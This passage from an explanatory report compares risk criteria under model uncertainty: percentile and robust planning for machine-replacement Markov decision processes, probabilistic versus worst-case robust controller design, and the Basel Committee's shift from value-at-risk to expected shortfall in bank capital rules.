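where the probability is over the plausible models. In the eight-stage example, y is 70.7 weeks for keeping the machine and 60 for trading it in. This is a quantile of expected returns, whereas the HIV planner maximised a quantile of the return itself.

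With α = 0.05, the owner accepts a 5% chance that the estimates are wrong for the whole factory, in which case all the machines may do worse than promised. This is different from accepting that 5% of the machines will do badly.

Delage and Mannor found that the problem is tractable when the transition probabilities are known and the uncertain rewards follow bell curves. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's expected return is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a). If the rewards have means r̄ and a covariance matrix Σ, this sum also follows a bell curve, and its α-quantile is

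y = x·r̄ − z √(xᵀΣx),

where z is 1.645 for α = 0.05 and 2.33 for α = 0.01. Maximising y is a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

The result can differ from both ordinary and robust planning. Suppose, for example, that a factory has many worn machines. Running one for another year is estimated to cost 100, with a standard deviation of 30, and repairing it is estimated to cost 110, with a standard deviation of 20. The errors in the two estimates are independent, and each is the same for every machine.

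| Policy | Share repaired | Expected cost per machine | Cost exceeded with 5% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (uses the best estimates) | 0% | 100 | 149 |
| Robust (each cost at its 5% bound) | 100% | 110 | 143 |
| Percentile, α = 0.05 | 60% | 106 | 134 |

The percentile policy repairs some machines and runs the others, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be badly wrong. It beats the robust policy on both measures. The robust planner assumes both costs are at their bounds, which puts the cost of the mixture at 145, so its calculation leaves out the benefit of spreading the risk.

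For general uncertainty in the rewards or the transitions, the percentile problem is NP-hard. It is hard partly because the planner has to choose which models to ignore, and the best choice depends on the policy. With 100 equally likely models and α = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to choose the five to ignore. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) approach this kind of problem with mixed-integer programs, which can use a yes-or-no variable to mark each model as counted or ignored. For larger cases, they use faster heuristics.

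For uncertain transitions, Delage and Mannor use an approximation that starts from the average return over the plausible models, which can differ from the return under the average model. Suppose a machine leaves a stage each week with a probability of either 0.05 or 0.15, both equally likely. The average probability, 0.1, gives an expected stay of 10 weeks. But the expected stay is 20 weeks under one model and 6.7 under the other, which averages 13.3. A second-order correction, which uses the variance of the estimate, raises the 10-week figure to 12.5.

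*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, gives the error of the resulting policy under the percentile criterion as at most on the order of

1 / √(αN*),

where N* measures how much data there is on the least-observed part of the process. The approximation works because plausible models lie close together when data are plentiful, so the average and the percentile nearly agree. It is weakest for rare events. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0005 requires 100 times as much data for the same bound. The function to maximise also has many local peaks, although Delage and Mannor found useful solutions by searching it.

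### What happened on the test machines

In the ten-state problem, *Robust Markov Decision Process* shows that the nominal policy loses performance even when the true transition probabilities differ only slightly from the estimates. Its remedy is to let a few common factors drive the transitions in many states. The worst case must then follow from one consistent choice of those factors instead of being chosen separately in every state, so the worst-case assumptions compound less.

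*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) uses a four-state machine with uncertain costs for replacing parts and for letting it age. The ageing cost has a long upper tail. A policy that maximises expected return never repairs, because the average ageing cost is too low to justify repairs. A cautious policy that maximises CVaR over the possible costs is a mixture, as in the factory above. It sometimes repairs in states 2 and 3 and always repairs in state 4.

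CVaR is a natural choice here because the tail is long. In the eight-stage example, where the errors follow bell curves, the CVaR of the expected life at α = 0.05 is 68.3 weeks, close to the quantile of 70.7 weeks.

*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* compared five models on Delage and Mannor's factory set-up. A model that combined expected and worst-case performance always did at least as well as the better of a chance-constrained model and a distributionally robust one. This is some evidence against using either extreme alone, though it comes only from a simulated factory.

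*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that caution is useful when data are limited. Its planner has a single record of one machine, produced by an unknown repair policy, and must propose a better policy. Of three methods compared over repeated trials, a robust one most often found the best policy when the record had up to about 400 observations, even though the other two had the advantage of independent samples. Longer records improve the estimates, so a robust method has less to protect against.

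Other recent work keeps the strict worst case but limits where it applies. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) considers an owner who wants to minimise a machine's expected working cost while keeping its opportunity cost below a limit, using a policy that remains effective for all transition probabilities in the set. Shahri Majarshin (2025), in *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance*, builds the set from degradation data, so the data determine how much the planner must guard against.

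In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), an attacker alters the reading of the machine's wear. Policies trained to be more risk-averse tend to repair the machine earlier, which leaves a margin if it is more worn than the reading suggests. Early repair would be less clearly cautious if the main uncertainty were how long the repair would take, as when a normal repair can turn into a long one.

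### Smaller uncertainty sets

A robust planner can use the percentile criterion to decide how large to make the uncertainty set. Planners usually choose a set that contains the true model with probability 1 − α. In 2019 Petrik and Russel pointed out that this is more than the guarantee requires. The worst return over the set only has to be low enough, and the set can leave out most of the plausible models.

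The difference can be large, as in the case of the eight-stage machine. Suppose the set is a ball around the best estimates, with distance measured in standard deviations. To contain 95% of the models, the ball needs a radius of 3.94, and its worst model has an expected life of 57.7 weeks. With a radius of 1.645, the worst model has an expected life of 70.7 weeks. This is exactly the 5% quantile, so the smaller ball gives a 95% guarantee even though it contains less than 5% of the models. Most of the models outside it are no worse than its worst model, because their long stages make up for their short ones or because the machine lasts longer than estimated.

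Petrik and Russel's method takes candidate value functions, which are guesses at how good each state is, and builds a small set of models that gives a cautious enough estimate for every candidate. The method therefore doesn't guard against model errors that have no effect on the return.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a small example to show how much such errors can matter. Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of records, without further experiments. In the example, one action leads to either of two good outcomes, each worth 0.25, or to a bad one worth −1. Their average probabilities under the distribution over models are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and α is 0.2. A standard set built from 100 sampled models allows the three probabilities to differ from these averages by a total of 0.277. The worst model in the set gives the bad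 outcome a probability of 0.18, so the planner can guarantee an expected return of only 0.025.

The exact quantile is about 0.153, six times as much. Under the assumed distribution, the chance that the bad outcome has a probability of 0.18 or more is only about 2%, although the planner was willing to ignore 20%. Most of the uncertainty is about how probability is divided among the good outcomes, which doesn't affect the return. This uncertainty still makes the set too large, and the worst-case calculation then uses the whole allowance to raise the probability of the bad outcome.

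*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) keeps rectangular sets but adapts their shape to the values of the next states. In the example, a good shape would be wide in the direction that moves probability between the two good outcomes and narrow towards the bad one. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses no explicit sets and instead takes a quantile of the value at each state and action. This gives the right answer for the single decision above, but the pessimism can still compound over many decisions. Taking the 5% quantile separately in each of the eight stages again gives 53.7 weeks instead of 70.7.

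### Where the probabilities of the models come from

All these gains depend on a distribution over models, which Su says can come from expert judgement, Bayesian inference from data, or equal weights on every candidate model. With any of these, the stated α may not be the real chance of a shortfall.

The assumption of independent errors is especially doubtful. In the eight-stage example, suppose the owner took all the estimates from a cool factory and the new one is hot, so that wear is faster in every stage. If the eight errors are perfectly correlated, the 5% quantile is 53.7 weeks, the same as the robust figure that earlier looked absurdly pessimistic. The chance that the expected life is below the 70.7 weeks calculated under independence is then 28%, not 5%. An owner who uses the percentile criterion should trade the machine in if the correlation between the errors exceeds about 0.52,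 but a robust planner gets this case right without needing to know the correlation.

One precaution is to consider a range of distributions. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* proves that, in its setting, a chance constraint that must hold for every distribution in the range is equivalent to an ordinary one with an adjusted α. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) applies a similar idea to a ten-state machine whose maintenance costs have an uncertain distribution. If the owner of the eight-stage machine trusts the mean of 80 weeks and the standard deviation of 5.7, but not the bell curve, a standard inequality replaces the multiplier 1.645 with √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36, which lowers the guaranteed life to 55.3 weeks. A bell curve would give the same figure only if α were lowered from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 150,000. The inequality doesn't protect against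 errors in the mean or the standard deviation.

The method in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) needs less information. The owner states several nested ranges and a minimum probability for each, and the planner maximises expected return under the worst distribution that fits. Suppose the owner is certain that the average time in each stage is at least 4 weeks, and 90% sure that it is at least 8. The worst distribution gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 weeks per stage, or 60.8 in total, which is just enough for the owner to keep the machine. The certain bound alone would give 32. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) also allows separate ranges, which suits a machine that might have come from either of two suppliers. In the paper's simulations, which included a machine replacement problem, this extension did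 better than the nominal, robust and nested methods.

An owner can also plan without a prior. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) derives a confidence region from the observed history of the process and plans for the worst model inside it. With the chosen confidence, the policy does at least as well as its worst-case score. Requiring the region to contain the true parameters brings back some of the excess caution that the percentile criterion avoids.

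The prior matters most for failures that nobody has seen. Suppose a machine has run for 50 weeks without a sudden breakdown. One owner, who started by treating every weekly breakdown probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, is now 95% sure that it is below 5.7%. Another, whose prior favoured values near 0 and 1 but had only the weight of a fifth of an observation, is 95% sure that it is below 1.2%. The 95% confidence bound, which uses no prior, is 5.8%. Suppose also that a breakdown costs 1,000 and a weekly service that prevents it costs 30. At α = 0.05, the first owner allows for a weekly loss of 57 and pays for the service, while the second allows for 12 and skips it.

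After 5,000 weeks without a breakdown, both bounds are a hundred times lower, and both owners decline the service. But if a breakdown costs 100,000, they disagree again, with allowances of about 60 and 12.

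## Feedback controllers: when a worst-case design is the riskier one

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and adjusts an input to keep it on target, as an autopilot does with an aircraft's heading. The system is stable if disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. Stability depends on physical parameters such as mass and friction, whose values engineers know only approximately. In robust control, the engineer sets bounds on the parameters and looks for a controller that keeps the system stable for every combination of values within those bounds. The bounds play the same role as the uncertainty set in the machine replacement problem.

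Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argue in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that a controller working for every value inside the bounds can be more dangerous than a probabilistic design, which accepts a small risk of failure within them.

### Values outside the bounds

The argument's first premise is that bounds leave out some values that can occur. In a cylindrical tank that drains through an outlet, for example, liquid slightly disturbed from its normal level H returns to it at a rate proportional to 1/√H. This rate doubles if H falls to a quarter of its value and grows without limit as H approaches zero, so a design that assumes any finite range for the rate excludes some levels.

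The engineer has to leave out other values because no controller could handle them. Consider the system

dx/dt = px + qu,

where x is the deviation from the target and u is the controller's input. Without any input, the deviation grows at rate p, or shrinks if p is negative. The parameter q is the strength of the input. If p is positive and q is zero, the deviation grows whatever the controller does, so a robust design is possible only if the bounds exclude this combination.

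Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for linear systems with one input and one output. If a controller stabilises such a system for all values inside finite bounds, some value outside those bounds makes it unstable. That value may not be possible in practice, for example because it would require a negative mass.

The next step concerns probability. A worst-case designer treats values outside the bounds as impossible. If they are possible, the design fails with probability

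P(outside) × P(failure, given outside),

which the designer has never calculated. A probabilistic design can also fail outside the bounds, and it has the accepted risk inside them as well. It is still safer overall if it fails less often outside by more than the risk it accepts inside. Chen and colleagues expect this to happen often, because a worst-case designer puts all the effort into the values inside the bounds and none into the rest. That is plausible, but it depends on the controllers, so they work through an example.

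### A worst-case controller that fails 112 times as often

In the system above, the parameter p has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10, and q has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. Both follow bell curves, and they are independent. The worst-case designer allows each parameter to differ from its mean by up to 17, so p lies between −27 and 7 and q between 3 and 37.

Controller A responds to a smoothed version of x, with a long-run strength of 3. It keeps the system stable if p < 10 and p < 3q. The first condition arises because smoothing delays the response. Controller B responds to x directly, with a strength of 2, and keeps the system stable if p < 2q.

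The hardest combination inside the bounds is p = 7 and q = 3. Controller A passes because 7 is less than both 10 and 9, but B fails because 7 is more than 6. The worst-case designer therefore chooses A.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bounded region where it is stable | 100% | 99.98% |
| Probability of failure inside the bounds | 0 | 0.00007% |
| Probability of failure outside the bounds | 2.3% | 0.02% |
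| Total risk of failure | 1 in 44 | 1 in 4,900 |

The bounds contain only 91% of the probability. Controller A fails whenever p is at least 10, which is two standard deviations above its mean, so it fails with a probability of 2.3%. For B, the difference p − 2q has a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so B fails only when the difference is more than 3.5 standard deviations above its mean. Controller A, the worst-case design, is therefore 112 times as likely to fail as B. In a second example, with bounds that contain 99% of the probability, the ratio is about 22,000.

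B's advantage comes almost entirely from the region outside the bounds, not from accepting failures inside them. The shape of the bounds makes this harder to see, because a limit of 17 is 3.4 standard deviations for q but only 1.7 for p. If the designer had measured both parameters in standard deviations, the margins would have been 2 for A and 2.5 for B, and the worst-case criterion would have favoured B.

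A third controller, which responds directly to x with a strength of 3, weakens the example further. It is stable whenever p < 3q, which holds everywhere inside the original bounds, and its total risk is about 1 in 19,000. A worst-case design can therefore be safer than B. But A also meets the worst-case requirement, so that requirement alone gives no basis for choosing between A and the third controller.

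The figure of 112 also depends on the assumed distribution. If p and q were perfectly negatively correlated, A would be only about four times as risky as B. If the bounds contained every possible value, A would never fail and B would be the riskier controller.

A companion paper, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2006), points out that designers generally do not know how much probability their bounds cover. It recommends calculating how the stable share of the region changes as the bounds widen. In its example, A tolerates deviations of up to 49.6 in each parameter and B only 46.4, so A looks more robust. But with bounds of 60, B is stable in 92.5% of the region and A in only 84%.

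### Designing for a random sample

Comparing two given controllers is easier than finding a good one. For that, Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. The engineer chooses ε, the fraction of parameter values for which the controller may fail, weighted by their probability.
2. The engineer draws N parameter values, or scenarios, independently from their probability distribution.
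3. A computer finds the controller with the best worst case over those N scenarios.

A sample of 

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

is large enough, according to the tutorial by Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), *The scenario approach for systems and control design*. Here d is the number of quantities the computer can adjust, including the bound on the cost that it minimises. The parameter β covers bad luck in the draw, since the scenarios might by chance all be similar. With probability at least 1 − β, the resulting controller meets its requirements for all parameter values except a fraction of at most ε.

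With ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the formula gives 200 × (13.816 + 10) = 4,763.1, so the engineer needs 4,764 scenarios. Changing one setting at a time has very different effects:

| ε | β | d | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 4,764 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹² | 10 | 7,527 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 22,764 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 47,632 |

Extra confidence is cheap because β appears only inside a logarithm. The number of uncertain parameters does not appear at all. The formula is also a convenient overestimate. Campi and colleagues give an exact condition,

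Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

which about 3,260 scenarios satisfy in the first case.

The guarantee requires convexity, meaning that for any parameter value, a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. In a convex problem, at most d of the scenarios determine the solution, and removing any other leaves it unchanged. The design can fail on a new scenario only if that scenario would be one of the at most d that determine the solution for all N + 1 scenarios together. Since all N + 1 come from the same distribution, the chance of this is at most d/(N + 1), or 0.21% with 4,764 scenarios and d = 10. The formula requires a larger sample than this average suggests because the limit of ε has to hold for almost every sample drawn.

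The engineer obtains a chance constraint, with ε in the role of α. Imposing it directly is usually difficult because, as with the percentile criterion for machines, the engineer would have to decide which parameter values to ignore. Campi and Garatti (2011) note that the set of acceptable designs is then generally not convex, even if each separate requirement is. The scenario approach avoids that decision by solving a worst-case problem over a short list of parameter values. Very rare values have little influence because the list is unlikely to include them.

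Campi and colleagues demonstrate the method on a controller that cancels measurable noise in a system with four uncertain coefficients. The design variables are two controller settings and a bound on the output variance, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, they need 5,206 scenarios. The resulting controller keeps the output variance at or below 1.16 for at least 99% of the possible systems. A controller tuned to the best estimates of the coefficients removes the noise completely if those estimates are right, but for some other systems the output variance exceeds 1.16.

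In Chen and colleagues' example, 4,764 scenarios drawn from the full bell curves would include about 109 in which controller A fails, so the engineer would reject it. If the scenarios came only from inside the bounds, A would pass every time. Sampling reveals the risk only if the distribution includes the values outside the bounds.

Giving up a few scenarios can also improve performance considerably. In *A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design*, Crespo, Slagel and Kenny (2024) designed a controller for 100 scenarios, each a version of an uncertain system. When they let the optimizer ignore four of them, the objective it was minimizing fell by 48%. They warn that a design can fit its scenarios too closely. Their first controller met the requirements in all 100, but an arbitrarily small change to one scenario would have made it fail. The sample-size formula does not apply here because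 their problem was not convex. Even if it did, 100 scenarios with d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁶ would only limit the failing fraction to 48%.

### What a guarantee over all values adds

Robust control can find dangerous combinations that a sample misses. Roos, Biannic and Evain (2022), in *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ*, measured how strongly a disturbance could affect the pointing of a satellite model with 17 uncertain parameters, each allowed to vary by 11%. The peak effect was 0.0101 with the parameters at their best estimates, and the highest value in 100,000 random samples was 0.0111. A worst-case search called µ-analysis found a combination with a peak of 0.0289. It took 9 seconds, compared with 1,300 seconds for the sampling. Under a disturbance at the frequency of that peak, the pointing error was about 15 times that of the worst random sample.

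Roos and colleagues then calculated an upper bound on the probability of this problem. Their software divides the range of parameter values into small regions and proves that performance is acceptable in as many as possible. The remaining regions had a total probability of at most 0.001% if all values within the 11% limits were equally likely. At that probability, 100,000 random samples would miss the problem 37% of the time. Under one bell-shaped distribution, the upper bound fell to about 2 in 100 million. They conclude that engineers who know the parameters well need not reject the controller, but that others should improve the design or measure the parameters better.

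The two methods are most useful together here. The worst-case search identified a failure that engineers could examine, and its probability helped them decide whether it mattered. *STOchastic Worst case Analysis Toolbox (STOWAT)* (2025), a poster from the French space agency CNES, reports that Airbus and Thales were evaluating the software for the space industry.

A guarantee over all values also remains useful when a product is made in large numbers. If a manufacturer builds 10,000 units whose parameters vary according to the sampled distribution, a limit of ε = 0.01 permits 100 faulty units, while a valid worst-case guarantee permits none.

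The other part of the reply is that robust control needs only bounds, whereas sampling needs a distribution. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes the scenario bound as "distribution-free", but this means only that the formula for N is the same for every distribution. The scenarios must still be drawn from the real system's distribution. Campi and colleagues allow engineers to use a distribution that only reflects the importance of different values, but then ε is no longer the probability of failure.

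A suitable distribution may be unavailable when a product is new and has no manufacturing record, or when an adversary can influence the parameters. Simulated data do not fully solve the problem because reality always differs from the simulator, as *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out.

Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, show how much the choice of distribution can matter. They consider a circuit that has two uncertain capacitors and must keep its output voltage within 96.3 volts. If all values within the tolerances are equally likely, the circuit meets the requirement 69% of the time. This falls to 49% under the least favourable distribution that is symmetric about the middle of the range and never makes a large deviation more likely than a small one. An engineer can use the lower figure without knowing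 the exact distribution, but still has to assume that the deviations are independent and the bounds are correct.

Engineers can also keep the worst-case requirement for stability and relax it only for performance. Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust H∞ control under stochastic requirements* for a flexible spacecraft with 43 uncertain parameters. They replaced the worst-case performance measures with CVaR at α = 0.05, which reduced the effect of sensor noise on the control commands by about 30%. But the worst value of a second measure, the safety margin against instability, fell to about half the required level. None of 10,000 random samples came close to that value.

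Their CVaR figures assume that the distributions of all 43 parameters are known exactly. The stability requirement depends only on the parameters' bounds, and a separate worst-case search found no unstable combination of values within them. If the distributions are wrong but the bounds are right, the spacecraft may perform worse than predicted but should still be stable.

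## Bank capital rules: value-at-risk and what it leaves uncounted

The spacecraft engineers used CVaR to relax a worst-case requirement that was too strict, but bank regulators turned to it because they found a quantile too lenient. Banks hold bonds, shares and currencies that they trade for short-term profit, and a fall in prices can cost them more than they can afford. Regulators therefore make them hold capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors, agrees international standards for this capital, and its members write them into national law.

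A worst-case criterion would end most trading, because a bank can lose the whole price of a share and an unlimited amount on some of the options it sells. The Committee therefore chose a quantile.

### The 1996 rule

The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the rule. A bank could use its own model, based on at least one year of data, to calculate its 99% value-at-risk every day. This is the loss at the α = 0.01 quantile of its return over the next ten trading days. Its capital requirement was the larger of two numbers:

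- the previous day's value-at-risk
- three times the average value-at-risk over the preceding 60 business days.

Suppose a bank's one-day value-at-risk is steady at $10 million. The Committee let banks scale up one-day figures to ten days. If daily price changes are independent and follow a bell curve, the right factor is √10, so the ten-day value-at-risk is $31.6 million and the requirement is three times that, or $94.9 million.

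Banks complained that a multiplier of 3 was too high. The Committee replied that large price movements are more common than a normal distribution implies, that volatility can change abruptly, and that models cannot capture exceptional events. The multiplier was therefore a rough allowance for losses beyond the quantile.

The protection a bank gets from holding capital of three times its value-at-risk depends on the true distribution of returns. If returns follow a bell curve, a loss that large should occur in about one ten-day period in 670 billion. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for volatile markets, it occurs in about one period in 2,300, or once in 90 years. If the bank assumes a bell curve but has the standard deviation right, a multiplier of 3 is nearly enough to cover the true 99% value-at-risk of any symmetric distribution. Chebyshev's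 inequality limits that value-at-risk to 7.07 standard deviations, which is 3.04 times the bell-curve figure.

### The losses of 2007 to 2009

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) concludes that the capital required for trading before the financial crisis "proved insufficient to absorb losses" and gives several reasons. Models relied on recent data, so requirements were low after years of calm and rose during the crisis, when banks could least afford it. The rules assumed that a bank could sell or hedge its positions within ten days, but markets became illiquid and banks had to hold them for much longer. The prices of some structured credit products had hardly moved before the crisis, so the models treated them as safe. The Committee also says that value-at-risk "incentivised banks to take on tail risk", meaning the risk of rare, very large losses.

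Only the last of these is a fault of the quantile itself. A different criterion cannot correct a model based on the wrong period. Suppose a bank fits a bell curve to a calm year, and the standard deviation then triples. Losses exceed the 99% value-at-risk on 22% of days instead of 1%, and they would exceed the CVaR at α = 0.025 about as often.

In July 2009 the Committee introduced a stopgap known as Basel 2.5. It kept the existing charge and added a second one based on stressed value-at-risk, which is calculated as though markets were under severe stress.

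### From value-at-risk to CVaR

The Committee first proposed replacing value-at-risk with CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, in a May 2012 consultation paper also called *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). The 2013 paper argues that expected shortfall accounts for both the size and the likelihood of losses beyond the threshold. It also lowers the confidence level from 99% to 97.5% (from α = 0.01 to α = 0.025), at which the Committee expected expected shortfall to capture broadly as much risk as value-at-risk did at 99%.

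For normally distributed losses, the old measure (99% value-at-risk) is 2.33 standard deviations and the new one (97.5% CVaR) is 2.34. Under the t distribution above, the new measure is 11% higher than the old. The difference is largest for a position that rarely loses anything. If a position loses 100 with probability 0.5% and nothing otherwise, its value-at-risk is 0 and its CVaR is 20.

The new rule also deals with the problem of calm data. Under the 2013 proposal, a bank searches the years since at least 2005 for the 12-month period that would give its current portfolio the highest CVaR. This combines two criteria from earlier sections, because the bank takes the worst case over the periods and CVaR within each one. Many of today's instruments have no prices going back that far, so the bank uses a reduced set of risk factors with long histories and scales up the result:

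CVaR = CVaR(reduced set, stress) × CVaR(full set, now) / CVaR(reduced set, now).

If the reduced set gives 60 in the stress period and 20 now, and the full set gives 24 now, the bank's figure is 60 × 24/20 = 72. The method assumes that the missing factors would have added the same proportion of risk in the stress period as they add now.

The Committee published the standard in 2016 and revised it in 2019. *The market risk framework* (2019) estimated that the revised version would raise market risk capital requirements by an average of 22% compared with Basel 2.5.

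Adoption has been slow. According to the Basel Committee, the new market risk rules were in force in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. The European Union was due to apply them in full from January 2027, but in June 2026 the European Commission decided to delay this until the end of 2029 so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage (Reuters, 2026, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*). EU governments and the European Parliament had six months to veto the delay. As of May 2026, the United States had published a proposal with no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

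Where the rules do apply, a bank can avoid calculating its own CVaR by using the standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk weights. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that the Bank of Montreal and UBS chose this approach. Regulators have since considered softer rules for internal models, but Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of these models.

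### When diversification looks harmful

The Committee objected mainly that value-at-risk ignores the size of extreme losses. Value-at-risk can also penalise a bank for spreading its risks. Suppose two independent bonds each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. At α = 0.05, each has a value-at-risk of 0, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. But the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so a bank that holds both has a value-at-risk of 100.

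A bank that wants a low value-at-risk should therefore buy two units of the same bond:

| Holding | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing 200 | Value-at-risk, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units of one bond | 4% | 4% | 0 | 160 |
| One unit of each bond | 7.84% | 0.16% | 100 | 103.2 |

Value-at-risk ranks the concentrated holding as safer even though it is 25 times as likely to lose 200, whereas CVaR ranks it as riskier.

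Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, turned this objection into a formal requirement. They call a risk measure ρ coherent if it satisfies four axioms. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, states them for losses X and Y:

- Monotonicity: if X is always at least as large as Y, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss c adds c to the risk, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
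- Positive homogeneity: multiplying a position by k ≥ 0 multiplies its risk by k, so ρ(kX) = kρ(X).
- Subadditivity: combining positions never creates extra risk, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Value-at-risk satisfies the first three axioms but not the fourth, since 100 is more than 0 + 0. CVaR satisfies all four. The third axiom is open to doubt, because a position ten times as large may be more than ten times as hard to sell in a crisis. *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) describes a wider class of convex risk measures that does not require it.

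With a subadditive risk measure, the sum of the desks' figures is never less than the figure for the whole bank, so managers of a large bank can control its total risk by limiting each desk. Value-at-risk is not subadditive. Suppose 100 trading desks each hold a different bond that loses 100 with probability 0.9%, and the failures are independent. Every desk correctly reports a 99% value-at-risk of 0, but the bank's value-at-risk is 400.

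Value-at-risk is subadditive at the usual levels if returns jointly follow bell curves. The fault also disappears for the two original bonds at α = 0.01, where the value-at-risk is 100 for each bond and 100 for the pair. At that level, it reappears for pairs of bonds that each fail with a probability between about 0.5% and 1%. The fault arises when losses are rare enough to ignore separately but not together.

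Artzner and colleagues also prove that every coherent measure is a worst case over models, equal to the highest expected loss under some set of probability distributions. For expected value, the set contains only the original distribution. For the worst-case criterion, it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. For CVaR, it contains those that multiply each outcome's probability by no more than 1/α. At α = 0.05 this factor is 20, so a bond's 4% chance of failure can rise to 80%, which gives an expected loss of 80, the bond's CVaR. The worst-case criterion is therefore coherent too, so coherence alone is no reason for a regulator to prefer CVaR.

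### Moving losses beyond the cutoff

An investor who can adjust a whole portfolio has many more ways to satisfy a value-at-risk limit than the two-bond bank, which had only two holdings to choose from. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) analyses an investor who maximises expected utility while keeping the probability that final wealth falls below a fixed level to at most α.

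The investor meets the value-at-risk limit as cheaply as possible. Insuring against a crash is expensive relative to the crash's probability, because money is worth most when nearly everyone has lost some. The investor therefore insures against moderately bad market states and leaves the worst ones, up to a total probability of α, uninsured. Paying for this insurance leaves the investor with less money in the other states, including the uninsured ones.

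Suppose an investor has 100, and the market may end the year in one of three states. A claim that pays 1 in an ordinary year costs 0.64, one that pays 1 in a slump costs 0.34, and one that pays 1 in a crash costs 0.02. The investor maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, first with no risk limit and then with either value-at-risk or CVaR capped at 10, at α = 0.01.

| Limit | Wealth in an ordinary year (80%) | Wealth in a slump (19.5%) | Wealth in a crash (0.5%) |
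|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 57.4 | 25 |
| Value-at-risk of 10 | 107.8 | 90 | 21.6 |
| CVaR of 10 | 105.6 | 90 | 90 |

The value-at-risk limit protects the investor in a slump, which is far more likely than a crash, but it leaves the investor worse off in a crash than having no limit would. The CVaR limit costs only 2.2 more in an ordinary year and prevents most of the loss in a crash.

In Basak and Shapiro's model, investors with a value-at-risk limit often take larger risks than those without one and lose more when large losses occur. If many investors follow such a limit, the market becomes more volatile when it is falling and less volatile when it is rising. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of the loss instead.

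The logarithm restrains the investor in the example because it falls without bound as wealth approaches zero. A trader who maximises expected profit has no such restraint. Selling a claim that pays 100 in a crash brings in 2, while the expected payout is only 0.5. Because the probability of a crash is below α, each sale also lowers the trader's value-at-risk by 2, so a value-at-risk limit never stops the trader from selling more. The CVaR of one such sale at α = 0.01 is 48. This calculation supports the Committee's statement about incentives, although the 2013 paper does not estimate how much of the banks' losses came from such positions.

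### Two or three bad days a year

Both measures also depend on very little data. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed a 99% value-at-risk on two or three of them. A bank that estimates the quantile directly from one year of independent daily losses uses the loss on the third-worst day. There is a 12% chance that the true probability of a larger daily loss is more than 2%, and a 13% chance that it is less than 0.5%. Banks scale up daily figures to estimate ten-day losses because a year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, which provide even less data.

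A quantile has the advantage that a supervisor can check it by counting exceedances, which are losses larger than the value-at-risk. If the model is right, each day has a 1% chance of an exceedance, whatever the shape of the distribution. The 1996 rules used this test, called backtesting, to adjust the multiplier. The Committee's companion paper on backtesting kept the multiplier at 3 for up to four exceedances in 250 days, raised it to 3.4 for five, and increased it in steps to 4 for ten or more.

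The test is simple but weak. A bank with a correct model has an 11% chance of recording five or more exceedances and being penalized. A bank whose losses exceed the value-at-risk twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of avoiding a penalty. The test also ignores the size of exceedances, so if the value-at-risk is $10 million, a loss of $11 million counts the same as a loss of $11 billion.

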